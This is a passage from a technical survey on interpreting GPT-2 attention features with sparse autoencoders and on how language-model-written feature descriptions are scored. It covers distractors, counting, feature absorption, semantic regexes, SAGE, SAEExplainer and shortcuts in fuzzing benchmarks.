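Under softmax, attention to one key reduces the attention available to the others, so "unless 'twitter' came earlier" may not be a rule the model has learned. It may be learned if keeping the general web-address feature off in texts about Twitter helps the model. Or the head may have learned to attend to "twitter" for some other purpose, which weakens the web-address feature as a side effect.

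The head's other output features share its attention scores, so they might help to decide whether the general feature is off at "com" as a side effect or because later layers need it off. When "twitter" draws attention away from "://", it weakens every feature that depends on "://" and strengthens any feature with a positive value score for "twitter". If one of the strengthened features responds strongly to "twitter … com", a side effect is more likely. One could also restore the missing activation at "com" in a Twitter address and see whether the model's predictions get worse. If they did, later layers would seem to depend on the feature being off. Friedman and colleagues report neither test.

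The "twitter" exception seems more likely to be a side effect, because the token's value score is so close to zero. A head that had learned to suppress the feature could have given "twitter" a strongly negative value. Either way, the exception matters for predicting when the feature fires.

The exception "unless 'twitter' came earlier" should be attached to the query "com", because the search finds a distractor for one query at a time. The exception perhaps doesn't apply at "org", where "twitter" may attract little attention. At "com", however, "twitter" takes attention from every key, including those in the feature's other skip-gram pairs. A key that attracts much more attention than "twitter" could still activate the feature.

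### Counting with the help of the first token

A head that attends only to copies of one word cannot count them, because the weighted average of their values is the same however many there are. To count them, the head must also attend to something else. Friedman and colleagues point to theoretical constructions that use the first token for this.

Suppose the first token has a value of zero and nine times the softmax weight of a single copy of the word. Then $n$ copies together receive

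$$\frac{n}{n+9}$$

of the attention. Suppose also that each copy has a value of 4 and that the SAE's encoder subtracts 0.8.

| Copies | Attention to all copies | Weighted value | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.20 |

The attention rises gradually with each copy, but the threshold makes the feature activate only from the third copy on. A strong first token makes counts easier to tell apart. If the first token had the same weight as one copy, the first copy would receive 0.50 of the attention and the third would add only 0.08, about a sixth as much. With nine times that weight, the third copy adds 0.07, about two thirds as much as the first copy.

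The count is still not exact, because other words also receive some attention. If 50 other words each have a tenth of the weight of one copy, the denominator grows by 5. Three copies then receive only 0.18 of the attention, and the feature stays off until a fourth is added. A longer text would require even more copies, so the feature responds to something between a count and a frequency.

There is much less evidence for counting in GPT-2 small than for distractors. Friedman and colleagues say they isolated a few examples and illustrate one, a feature of head 10 in the first layer that fires on "games". Its strongest activation is 0.79, in a passage that mentions the word four times. The activation is 0.63 in a passage with three mentions, and 0.58 and 0.51 in two passages with two mentions each.

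The order fits a counting rule, but four passages are too few to show much, and they also differ in topic and length. The one with four mentions is about people who play video games, the one with three is about old PC and Nintendo games, and the one with the lowest activation is from a sports report. Words like "play", "video" and "Nintendo" might also raise the activation, in which case the feature would respond to the topic as well as the count. Length may matter too, since the passage that reaches 0.58 is a short phrase about smartwatch games, with few other words to receive attention.

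All four passages are also among the feature's top examples, so they do not show what happens after a single mention. The activation might be zero, as in a switch, or just lower. A fairly easy test would be to take the passage with four mentions and replace "games" with an unrelated plural noun, one mention at a time, while keeping the last mention and the rest of the text. Under a counting rule, the activation should fall with each replacement, whereas under a plain "[games] … [games]" rule, the feature should stay on until only one mention is left. The paper reports no such edits and no automatic search for counting rules, so it is unclear how common these rules are.

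### When the dictionary causes the silence

Friedman and colleagues compare the web-address feature to a known flaw of SAEs, which can also produce a feature with odd exceptions. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) examined a feature in Gemma 2 2B that seems to fire on words starting with "s" but does not fire on "short". Another feature, which fires on variants of "short", carries the first-letter information instead. They call this "feature absorption".

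The feature for "short" points about a fifth as much in the "starts with s" direction as the general feature does. But on "short" it is about five times as active as the general feature usually is, so it supplies a similar amount of first-letter information. When Chanin and colleagues ablated the "short" feature, the model became much worse at naming the word's first letter. When they first removed the "starts with s" component from the feature's direction, ablating the rest had no significant effect.

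Absorption occurs because SAE training penalizes total activation. Suppose "starts with s" and "short" correspond to two perpendicular directions of length 1. Representing "short" with two features takes a total activation of 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature pointing along their sum can reproduce the same vector with an activation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, provided the "starts with s" feature stays off. Chanin and colleagues trained a small SAE on artificial data with four known features. It recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only together with another. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones.

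The exceptions can be few and hard to guess. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of benchmarks for SAEs, gives the example of a feature that fires on 95% of words starting with "s" and misses an arbitrary 5%. The specific feature that fires in place of a general one need not be a true subcategory of it. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* examined an SAE whose "s" feature missed 682 tokens that start with the letter. A feature for the fragment "st" fired in its place on 306 of them, but it also fires on "estanding", which starts with "e". The SAE was a Top-K SAE, which keeps only a fixed number of the highest-scoring features for each input. The "s" feature usually had a positive score on the tokens it missed, but other features scored higher.

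Absorption can silence a feature, as a distractor can, but at a different stage. A distractor draws the head's attention away from "://", so the head's output contains less of what "://" would have supplied. With absorption, the information is still in the vector, but the SAE assigns it to another feature. Adding "twitter" to a passage could silence the web-address feature in either case, so editing the text does not distinguish them. The attention weights might, because absorption in the output SAE leaves them unchanged.

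The search for distractors could also pick up absorption by mistake. If a specific feature has absorbed the Twitter cases, training may have tilted the general feature's detecting direction away from them. This would give "twitter" the negative value score that the search requires. The score in the published example is only −0.007, so absorption is unlikely to explain much there, but it could matter for distractors with strongly negative scores.

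One check would be to recalculate the value score using the direction that the feature writes into the reconstruction. *Feature Hedging* (2025) explains that under absorption, the direction a general feature writes stays correct, while its detecting direction changes so that the feature turns off when the specific feature is active. If "twitter" had a negative score only with the detecting direction, absorption would be a plausible cause, but the result would not be conclusive, because Chanin and colleagues caution that the two directions may differ for other reasons.

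Absorption in the input SAE would cause a different problem for rules. Suppose an input feature for vehicle words doesn't activate on "truck" because a separate "truck" feature activates instead. The head may still attend to "truck" as it does to any other vehicle, but a rule that mentions only the general feature would not cover this case. The description would then need an extra pair for "truck", and more pairs for any other exceptions. This could be one reason some features need such long lists.

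## Descriptions written by language models and how they are scored

A rule built from a model's weights is readable only if its input features have names. GPT-2 small has 24,576 input features at every layer, and the dictionaries of Friedman and colleagues add 294,912 output features, which is too many to name by hand. Researchers mostly have language models describe the features and other language models grade the descriptions. This work has largely covered MLP neurons and residual-stream features so far, so the scores may not carry over to attention features.

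### The explainer and the scorer

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the standard method, using OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2. It has three steps:

1. Run the model on a large amount of text and record where the neuron or feature is active.
2. Show some of the activating passages to an explainer, a language model that writes a short description of what they have in common.
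3. Give the description to a scorer, another language model (or the same one in a new conversation), which has to use it to predict activations in other passages.

OpenAI reported in its announcement of the same title that the vast majority of these first descriptions scored poorly and that GPT-4 still wrote worse ones than people did. Huang and colleagues later found high error rates even among the descriptions with the most confident scores.

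Neurons are hard to describe because many of them respond to unrelated things. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) applied the method to SAE features from the residual stream and MLP outputs of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected activations over 10 million tokens. For each feature, they showed Llama 3.1 70B 40 activating passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed. They estimated that describing a million features this way would cost $200.

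Given only passages with the strongest activations, the explainer wrote concise, specific descriptions that often failed on weaker activations. Its descriptions covered more of the feature's activity when the passages came from the whole activation range, but they were sometimes too broad to be useful. Rules involve the same trade-off between precision and coverage.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

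In simulation scoring, the method of Bills and colleagues, the scorer reads the description and a passage and predicts how active the feature is on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Predicting every token's activation takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually test only a few passages per feature, typically a mix of random passages and those that activate the feature most strongly.

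Paulo and colleagues argue that for sparse features, it matters more to predict whether the feature is active at all than how strongly. They introduced two cheaper tests:

- **Detection:** The scorer reads a whole passage and judges whether the feature is active anywhere in it.
- **Fuzzing:** The scorer reads a passage in which some tokens are marked and judges whether the marks are in the right places.

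Detection and fuzzing catch different mistakes. A description with the right topic but the wrong word can do well on detection, because the scorer doesn't have to identify where in the passage the feature is active. Fuzzing should expose this mistake. A description with the right word but without the necessary context can do well on fuzzing, and detection exposes the omission only if the word is common. Suppose a feature is active on some uses of "the", and its description is just "the word 'the'". If 5% of tokens are "the", about 80% of random 32-token passages contain it. The scorer would wrongly accept all of these, so its accuracy on equal numbers of active and inactive passages would be only 0.60. Few random passages contain a rarer word such as "then", so detection would seldom expose the same mistake there. The test of attention rules on random negatives has the same limitation.

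To see whether the scores agree with human judgement, Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well 81 descriptions fitted the text in 700 passages. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Two scores that need even less computation had much lower correlations. One (0.34) measures whether a language model assigns a higher probability to an activating passage when given the description. The other (0.32) compares numerical representations of the description and the passage.

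With Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer and 100 passages per feature, they put the cost of scoring 100,000 features at $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and between $3,600 and $18,700 for simulation. At that rate, detection scores for all 294,912 output features of GPT-2 small would cost about $1,700.

Scores with the same name are not always comparable between papers. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports the detection score as the area under a curve that compares hits with false alarms at every threshold, while other papers report accuracy.

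### Clarity, responsiveness and purity

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, proposed four scores, three of which concern what activates a feature. For clarity, a language model writes new passages from the description alone, and the researchers measure whether these activate the feature more than random natural text does. If $P$ is the probability that a random written passage has a higher activation than a random natural one, with ties counting as half, then

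$$\text{clarity} = |2P - 1|$$

A score of 0 means the written passages are no different from random text, and 1 means complete separation. The absolute value allows for neurons that represent a concept by becoming less active.

Responsiveness and purity use only natural passages, sampled across activation levels. The scorer rates each passage 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses the description, and the researchers discard the ambiguous 1s. Responsiveness applies the clarity formula to the passages rated 0 and those rated 2. Purity ranks the passages by activation and measures how consistently the top ones match the description, averaged over every cut-off.

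Puri and colleagues treat the feature as a detector and the description as what it should detect. Purity is therefore low when the feature is strongly active on passages that the description does not cover. For someone using the description as a rule, this is a failure of coverage, even though the formula for purity averages precision.

### One feature, three descriptions

Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI lab, discuss a version of the "don't stop" feature from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. To compare their scores, suppose the test has 100 active passages, 60 with "don't stop" and 40 with "won't stop", and 100 random inactive ones. Each passage has 32 tokens, and the feature is equally strong wherever it is active. If one token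 in 10,000 is "stop", there is a 73% chance that no inactive passage contains the word, so assume none does. Assume also that the scorer makes no mistakes and that, when asked to write passages about the word "stop", it uses "don't stop" or "won't stop" in one out of ten.

| Score | "stop" (too broad) | "stop" after "don't" (too narrow) | "stop" after "don't" or "won't" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
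| Detection | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Fuzzing | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Responsiveness | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Purity | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Clarity | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Five of the scores do not distinguish the broad description from the correct one, because the test contains no passages like "the bus will stop here", but clarity does, because the scorer writes such passages itself. However, the narrow description gets full marks on clarity, since every passage with "don't stop" activates the feature and nothing in the test involves "won't". Good evidence of both precision and coverage therefore requires a high score on clarity and on at least one of the others.

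Puri and colleagues found this pattern in a real feature that responds to the idiom "under someone's belt". Its description was "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high, but clarity was low, presumably because most of the written passages were about belts that people wear.

All three scores also depend on how capable the explainer is. In tests on SAE features from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, replacing Llama 3.2 1B with GPT-4o as the explainer raised clarity from 0.39 to 0.61, responsiveness from 0.56 to 0.80 and purity from 0.35 to 0.73. Showing the explainer 50 activating passages instead of five raised clarity only from 0.56 to 0.60. A larger dictionary lowered clarity, from 0.57 with about 16,000 features to 0.46 with about 65,000. Puri and colleagues suspect that the larger dictionary splits concepts more finely, making it harder for the explainer to find the exact wording.

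### Scores for what a feature does to the output

The fourth score of Puri and colleagues, which they call faithfulness, tests whether strengthening a feature makes the model write about what the description mentions. They multiply the feature's activation by several factors and let the model continue random passages, and the scorer counts how many continuations express the description. If $R_0$ is the share with the feature set to zero and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share at any factor, the score is

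$$\frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\ 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

For example, if the share rises from 5% to 24%, the score is 0.20. A feature that suppresses a concept gets a score near zero, however well the description fits.

This differs from being faithful to what the feature's activation depends on. A correct description of when the "stop" feature is active could easily score badly, because the feature may promote words that tend to follow "don't stop", which the description doesn't mention. Puri and colleagues found such a difference between two types of description. Descriptions based on the words a feature promotes scored 0.29 on faithfulness and 0.38 on clarity, while those based on activating passages scored 0.21 and 0.57.

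Paulo and colleagues use a similar intervention score. A language model reads text that the model being studied wrote with the feature strengthened, and the score is how much more probable the description becomes than after ordinary text. They tested this on residual-stream features from a late layer of Gemma 2 9B. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. One feature makes the model write words related to reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple pattern. Its detection score was 0.6, and guessing would score about 0.5. An accurate rule for an attention feature like this might be long even though the feature's effect is easy to name.

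Researchers usually average these scores over all the features in a dictionary, so a rarely active feature counts as much as a constantly active one. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, propose accounting for each feature's share of the total activation. In the hundreds of SAEs they examined, the features with the largest shares were harder to interpret than the rest, so a good average can hide poor descriptions of the most important features.

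### Semantic regexes

Free text can describe almost anything, but often vaguely. Lists of feature pairs are exact but can run to hundreds of entries. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) designed a small formal language that falls between the two. The paper's name refers to regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text. They developed the language by looking through thousands of features on Neuronpedia and adding a construct whenever they kept seeing a pattern it could not yet express.

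| Construct | What it matches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | An exact string | `[:symbol color:]` matches "color" |
| Lexeme | Any form of a word | `[:lexeme color:]` matches "colors" and "coloring" |
| Field | Words with related meanings | `[:field color:]` matches "red" and "blue" |
| Context | A pattern, but only within a topic | `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` matches "blue" in "a blue state" but not in "blue skies" |
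| Sequence | One pattern directly followed by another | `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` matches "6 p.m." |
| Alternation | Either of two patterns | "and" or "or" between two colours |
| Option | A pattern that may be missing | An optional colour in "a red rose" and "a daisy" |

The first three are primitives, the basic units of text, and the other four are modifiers that restrict or combine them. A computer can check a symbol without help, but a person or a language model has to decide whether a word belongs to a field or a passage to a context. Semantic regexes therefore confine the vagueness of free text to a few labelled places.

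Boggust and colleagues tested 100 features per layer from residual-stream SAEs for GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, using two dictionary sizes for Gemma. They used GPT-4o-mini to write and score the descriptions, and compared semantic regexes with free text from two existing prompts. The prompt based on Bills and colleagues lists every token and its activation in the five passages that activate the feature most strongly. The one based on Paulo and colleagues shows the top 20 passages as ordinary text with the active tokens marked. The table gives the mean scores for GPT-2 small and for Gemma with the smaller dictionary.

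| Score | GPT-2: Bills prompt | GPT-2: Paulo prompt | GPT-2: semantic regex | Gemma: Bills prompt | Gemma: Paulo prompt | Gemma: semantic regex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Detection | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Fuzzing | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Responsiveness | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
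| Purity | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Faithfulness (Puri) | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.38 |

Boggust and colleagues conclude that semantic regexes are as accurate as free text. The clarity scores support this, since semantic regexes roughly matched the better free-text prompt on all three dictionaries and clearly beat the other. On the remaining scores they were closer to the weaker prompt, and on purity they scored below both. In the paper's statistical test, which tolerates a shortfall of 5%, they qualified as no worse than free text on clarity for all three dictionaries, but on detection and responsiveness for only one dictionary each.

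In the "stop" example, a description that is too narrow has high clarity but low purity. Semantic regexes may well be too narrow, since the instructions ask for the simplest pattern that fits ten strong examples. Their low purity could also come from the scorer misreading the notation, which it knows only from a short definition and a few examples. Boggust and colleagues did see such mistakes. But when they repeated the comparison on 520 GPT-2 features with the more capable GPT-4o in both roles, the purity gap to the better prompt only fell from 0.13 to 0.12, so misreading is less likely to be the main cause.

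The structured descriptions had a median length of 41 characters, compared with 139 for free text from the Paulo prompt and 55 for free text from the Bills prompt. For a feature that responds to "54", one free-text description mentions a year, a time or a numeric reference that often goes with events, while the semantic regex is `[:symbol 54:]`.

Semantic regexes were also more consistent. For five features per layer of GPT-2 small, Boggust and colleagues generated five descriptions of each feature from different samples of activating text. Semantic regexes were identical 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% for the Bills prompt and 0% for the Paulo prompt. This measure puts long free text at a disadvantage, since two descriptions can mean the same thing in different words, but descriptions that a computer can compare directly are still useful. For example, two Gemma features in different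 layers respond to "Advertisement". Both have the description `[:symbol Advertisement:]`, which makes the overlap easy to find, whereas their free-text descriptions were worded differently.

Because the set of constructs is fixed, they can also be counted. In descriptions of 1,000 features per layer, the average number of components rose with depth, with fewer lexemes and more fields. Features in later layers seem to need longer and more abstract descriptions, which fits the finding that skip-gram rules perform worse there.

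### What people did with the structured descriptions

Boggust and colleagues also tested whether people understand the notation. They recruited 24 AI experts from their own organisation and chose 12 residual-stream features of GPT-2 small. Each participant saw three semantic regexes and three free-text descriptions from the Paulo prompt, each for a different feature. For each description, the participant wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that should not. The score was the highest activation among the three phrases minus the activation of the near miss, so a high score means that the participant could distinguish text that activates the feature from similar text that does not.

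Semantic regexes did at least as well as free text on nine of the 12 features. Where free text did worse, the extra words often misled people into treating an incidental remark as a condition. One feature is active on variants of "expected to", and its free-text description adds that the phrase often indicates anticipation or prediction. As a near miss, one participant offered a sentence about someone who doesn't know what the phrase "expected to" means, because the sentence anticipates nothing. The feature was strongly active on it. The semantic regex, `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]`, gives no reason to make this mistake.

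Another feature activates on times followed by "p.m.". Its free-text description mentions hours in the "p.m." format. One participant took this to mean any time in the evening and wrote phrases without the "p.m." that the feature needs. Everyone who saw the semantic regex for this feature included "p.m." in their phrases.

Free text was substantially better for two features whose semantic regexes were accurate but too terse. One is active on days of the week in full sentences. Its regex, `[:field days of the week:]`, led many people to write just "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. The free-text version mentioned days "indicating specific events", which prompted longer phrases. A terse description can also be too broad. A feature for famous musicians such as Taylor Swift is described as `[:field musician:]`, which wrongly suggests that it would also be strongly active on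 "guitarist".

The study is small, with an average of six people per description. The researchers chose features that had accurate descriptions in both formats, so the study shows how the format affects readers when the content is already right. The free text came from the prompt that produced the longest descriptions, so some of the benefit may come from brevity rather than the notation. A comparison with the 55-character descriptions could have separated the two effects.

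### Attention rules that the notation leaves out

Semantic regexes can express few of the rules that matter for attention. In a sequence, one pattern must come directly before the other, so `[:symbol If:][:symbol then:]` matches only "If then". The closest approximation to the skip-gram rule is probably `@{:context conditional sentence:}([:symbol then:])`. This may be easier to read, but it doesn't identify "If" as the word the head attends to, and it gives the wrong answer when "If" and "then" belong to unrelated sentences.

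The language also has no construct for "unless C came earlier", so it cannot directly express the exception for "twitter" in the web-address feature. An explainer could write "not about Twitter" as a context, because contexts accept free text, but this would bring back the vagueness that the notation is meant to reduce. The language can mark a pattern as optional, but it cannot express counts, such as a requirement that "games" has already occurred twice.

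It also has no variables. Kissane and colleagues' hand-written rule for their "board" feature, [X][board] … [X], requires the two Xs to be the same token, whatever that token is. A field can require both tokens to belong to the same category but not to be identical, so induction features, which are common in attention layers, would need a separate pattern for every X.

Programmers' regular expressions have standard ways to allow gaps, exclude a pattern, count repetitions and refer back to an earlier match, so the notation could probably be extended. Boggust and colleagues suggest that future languages might describe attention heads in particular. Getting an explainer to use an "unless" construct correctly would be harder, because the activating passages it is given contain no cases where a distractor kept the feature off.

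### Explainers that test their own hypotheses

An explainer that only reads examples cannot find out whether its description is too broad. OpenAI had already reported in 2023 that scores improved when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples and revised its description after seeing the activations. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, turned this into a longer process:

1. GPT-5 reads the ten passages that activate a feature most and proposes four hypotheses.
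2. For each hypothesis, it writes a test sentence, and the system measures the feature's actual activation on it.
3. Depending on the result, GPT-5 accepts the hypothesis, rejects it, refines it or tries a different test.
4. When every hypothesis has been accepted or rejected, or the turns run out, it combines the accepted ones into a final description.

One Qwen3-4B feature shows the advantage of testing descriptions. Neuronpedia's description, which GPT-5 wrote in a single pass, said the feature responded to English negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tried "won't" and "don't", got zero activation, and limited its final description to "can't". For a Gemma 2 2B feature related to locks in computer code, SAGE also tested "He turned the lock on the door" and found that the feature did not respond to ordinary locks.

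Han and colleagues tested ten features per layer in four layers each of GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 2 2B. The Qwen features came from transcoders and the others from residual-stream SAEs. They scored each description on generative accuracy, which is the share of sentences written from the description that activate the feature to more than half its known maximum, and on predictive accuracy, which is a simulation score on other passages. SAGE had higher generative accuracy than the single-pass descriptions in all 12 layers, by 0.28 on average. In layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20B, SAGE scored 0.67 and the single-pass descriptions scored 0.12. The average gain in predictive accuracy was only 0.07, and one layer showed no gain.

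The larger gain in generative accuracy is expected, because SAGE improves its descriptions by writing sentences and measuring the activation, which is nearly the same way that generative accuracy tests them. Like clarity, this score rewards narrow descriptions. The small gain in predictive accuracy suggests that SAGE mostly corrects descriptions that are too broad and adds less coverage. With only ten features per layer, the size of the gain in any one layer is uncertain.

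*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of feedback to train an explainer, so that the explainer does not need to run tests for each new feature. The explainer receives the feature's direction as a vector, which the researchers add to its residual stream at a placeholder in the prompt, and it reads no example passages. For this to work, the explainer is an instruction-tuned version of the model that the feature comes from.

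The explainer first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's descriptions. It then writes six candidate descriptions for each of several thousand features. Another language model writes four short texts for each candidate, and the candidate's score is the highest activation any of the texts produces. The explainer learns to prefer high-scoring candidates to plausible ones that score lower. The researchers then repeat this stage once with the improved explainer. One description changed from "HTML tags and their attributes" to the tags for superscript, and its generative accuracy rose from 0 to 1.

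The table gives generative accuracy, in per cent, for 300 residual-stream features per layer that were not in the training data. The first two columns cover descriptions that GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote from activating passages.

| Model and layer | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 20 | 21.0 | 40.0 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 31 | 27.8 | 49.4 | 54.5 |
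| Llama 3.1 8B, 15 | 33.9 | 55.7 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 25 | 27.9 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B, 10 | 37.6 | 44.4 | 53.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B, 22 | 16.2 | 18.8 | 26.6 |

SAEExplainer was best in every row, although switching from GPT-4o-mini to Claude usually made more difference than SAEExplainer's training did. That training rewards something close to generative accuracy, so the other results are more informative. In one of the other tests, a language model read three sets of text and had to pick the set that matched the description. The model containing the feature had written one of the sets with that feature strengthened. The judge chose correctly for 68–77% of SAEExplainer's descriptions in five of the layers, compared with 33% for guessing. In layer 22 of Gemma 2 27B, it chose correctly for only 38%, slightly below the 39% for Claude's descriptions.

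The best evidence comes from a test in which three human annotators read a description of each of 50 features and chose which of two similar texts activates the feature. They averaged 43.7 correct answers out of 50 with SAEExplainer's descriptions, 40.7 with Claude's and 31.0 with Neuronpedia's default ones. Guessing would average 25. Unlike tests that use random inactive text, this one includes near misses, and it does not depend on a language model's ability to write activating sentences.

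When He and colleagues increased the number of candidate descriptions per feature from two to ten, generative accuracy rose, but the descriptions became worse at identifying the feature's effect on the model's output. The researchers think that selecting for the highest activation narrows the descriptions.

### Adapting the pipeline to attention features

Semantic Regexes, SAGE and SAEExplainer did not test attention features, and Paulo and colleagues report results only for the residual stream and MLPs. The evidence on attention features comes from other methods, with Kissane and colleagues relying on human ratings and Friedman and colleagues scoring lists of feature pairs rather than sentences.

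The standard pipeline would probably need changes to work well on attention features. The version of the Paulo prompt that Boggust and colleagues used shows 32 tokens centred on the strongest activation, which leaves about 16 tokens before it. When "If" comes 20 tokens before "then", the excerpt omits it, and the explainer can only report that the feature responds to "then". Paulo and colleagues expected that features active over longer contexts would not be described well, and left them for later work. The test sentences can also be too short. One of SAGE's prompts asks for sentences of three to ten words, which leaves little room for an earlier word, a distractor or a count.

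Longer passages would only partly help, because the usual markings show where the feature is active but not which earlier word the head attended to. The explainer has to infer that word, and a longer passage has more candidates. Direct feature attribution already gives the contribution of every earlier position, so the prompt could mark the largest contributors in a second style. This would still not reveal a distractor, because its own contribution may be near zero.

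For absence rules, a system like SAGE could test hypotheses drawn from the weights. For the web-address feature, it could take the list of keys with higher attention scores than "://", write pairs of passages that differ only in whether they contain one of those words, and check whether that word turns the feature off.

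## Checking whether the scores measure what they claim to

In the fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia stores, the pattern of marked tokens is usually enough to give the right answer. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) tested a simple rule on 500 random features of a residual-stream SAE for GPT-2 small. The rule answers yes whenever the middle token of the passage is marked, without using the description. Its balanced accuracy was 0.979, while the language models that had scored these features averaged 0.838 over 1,001 runs. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of positive items accepted and the share of negative items rejected, so guessing gives 0.5.

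### How the marks give away the answer

The shortcut comes from how the software builds the test. Neuronpedia cuts each activating passage to 17 tokens around the feature's strongest activation, which puts the peak on the ninth token in 91.3% of cases. The software then marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the peak, so the ninth token almost always gets a mark.

An inactive passage has no activations to mark, so the software picks positions at random. But it resets its random number generator to the same seed each time, so the marks land on the same few positions in every inactive passage, and almost never on the ninth. The software also marks too many tokens in inactive passages. It averages the number of active tokens in the active passages, including weakly active ones, and gives each inactive passage that many marks, rounded up. Inactive passages end up with 3.6 marks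 on average, and active ones with 1.9. A rule that uses only the number of marks scores 0.969.

The stored runs do not include the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code and had to infer the seed. If the marks in inactive passages were spread at random instead, the middle-token rule would score 0.880, which is not clearly better than the language models. The counting rule does not depend on the seed.

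There is a simple limit on how well such rules can do. Let $\mathrm{TV}$ be the largest possible difference between the shares of active and inactive passages that meet some condition on their marks. Then any rule that reads only the marks has

$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \mathrm{TV})$$

and the best rule reaches this limit. If the ninth token carries a mark in 97% of active passages and 1% of inactive ones, $\mathrm{TV}$ is at least 0.96 and the best rule scores at least 0.98. If the marks follow the same distribution in both groups, no such rule can beat guessing.

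The cue takes other forms elsewhere. Neuronpedia's newer runs for Gemma 2 2B use longer passages where the peak can be anywhere, and the middle-token rule scores only 0.552 on them. The counting rule scores 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language models, though this result covers only 12 features. EleutherAI's current software always marks the 25th of 32 tokens in an inactive passage, so labeling a passage inactive whenever that token is marked scores 0.978.

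These results don't show that the language models use the shortcut. In the first 50 features, only 11 active passages per scorer had no mark on the middle token, and the three scorers each accepted nine or ten of them. They also rejected all five inactive passages with a mark there. A scorer that followed the middle-token cue would have done the opposite, though there are very few cases. The scorers' accuracy rises somewhat with the counting rule's accuracy (rank correlation of about 0.3), so it is still unclear whether the number of marks helps them.

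A scorer trained on such data is more likely to learn its quirks. Chen trained a small network on the stored passages to predict which tokens are active. On new features, its correlation was 0.526 with descriptions and 0.438 when trained without them. On ordinary text, the correlation for the version with descriptions fell to 0.193.

### What remains on natural text

Chen's first attempt at a cleaner test joined four stored snippets into one passage. This only moved the cue, because the peaks now fell in the middle of each snippet. The second attempt worked better. For each of 49 features, Chen cut 64-token windows from ordinary web text, usually five with the activation at a random position and five chosen at random. In simulation on these windows, predicting activity only on the middle token gave a correlation of 0.003, and predicting it only at the best single position for all features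 gave 0.015.

The main scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among given answers instead of generating text. It reached a correlation of 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, where each feature was paired with a description written for another. Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.194 with the real descriptions and 0.019 with the shuffled ones. Both models were therefore using information from the descriptions. About 0.285 of Jev's 0.331 came from picking out the right tokens within a passage, and the rest came from telling active passages from inactive ones.

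That split is worth reporting because simulation scores can come mostly from the easier part. OpenAI's published test sets for GPT-2 XL list each neuron's five most activating passages first. Predicting full activity on every token of those five passages, and none elsewhere, gave an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 did not see the order of the passages, so it could not have used this shortcut, but a method can evidently score well on this test without identifying which word activates the neuron.

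Jev's scores were higher on the stored snippets (0.478) than on natural windows for 44 of the 49 features. The two sets also differ in length and in their share of inactive passages, so the cue may not fully explain the gap. The ranking of the features changed less, with a rank correlation of 0.732. Chen's planned test did not detect a harmful change in the ranking, although with 49 features it could have missed a partial reshuffle. For now, comparing features within one test seems safer than comparing average scores between tests.

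Anyone who rebuilds such a test also has to include the beginning-of-text token. When Chen recomputed activations on the stored snippets without it, their median correlation with Neuronpedia's values was 0.082, compared with 0.978 when it was included. Without the token, the first real word gets the unusually large vector that the model would otherwise give to the opening token, and most of the SAE's activation falls on that word. Leaving the token out could also affect attention features in another way, because heads use the first token as an attention sink.

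### Good scores that did not survive new text

Huang and colleagues questioned the scores in 2023, before these tests. They examined 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose GPT-4 descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8, which put them among the top 0.6%. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and wrote sentences containing them. The researchers also searched a large corpus for text that activates the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fit the description.

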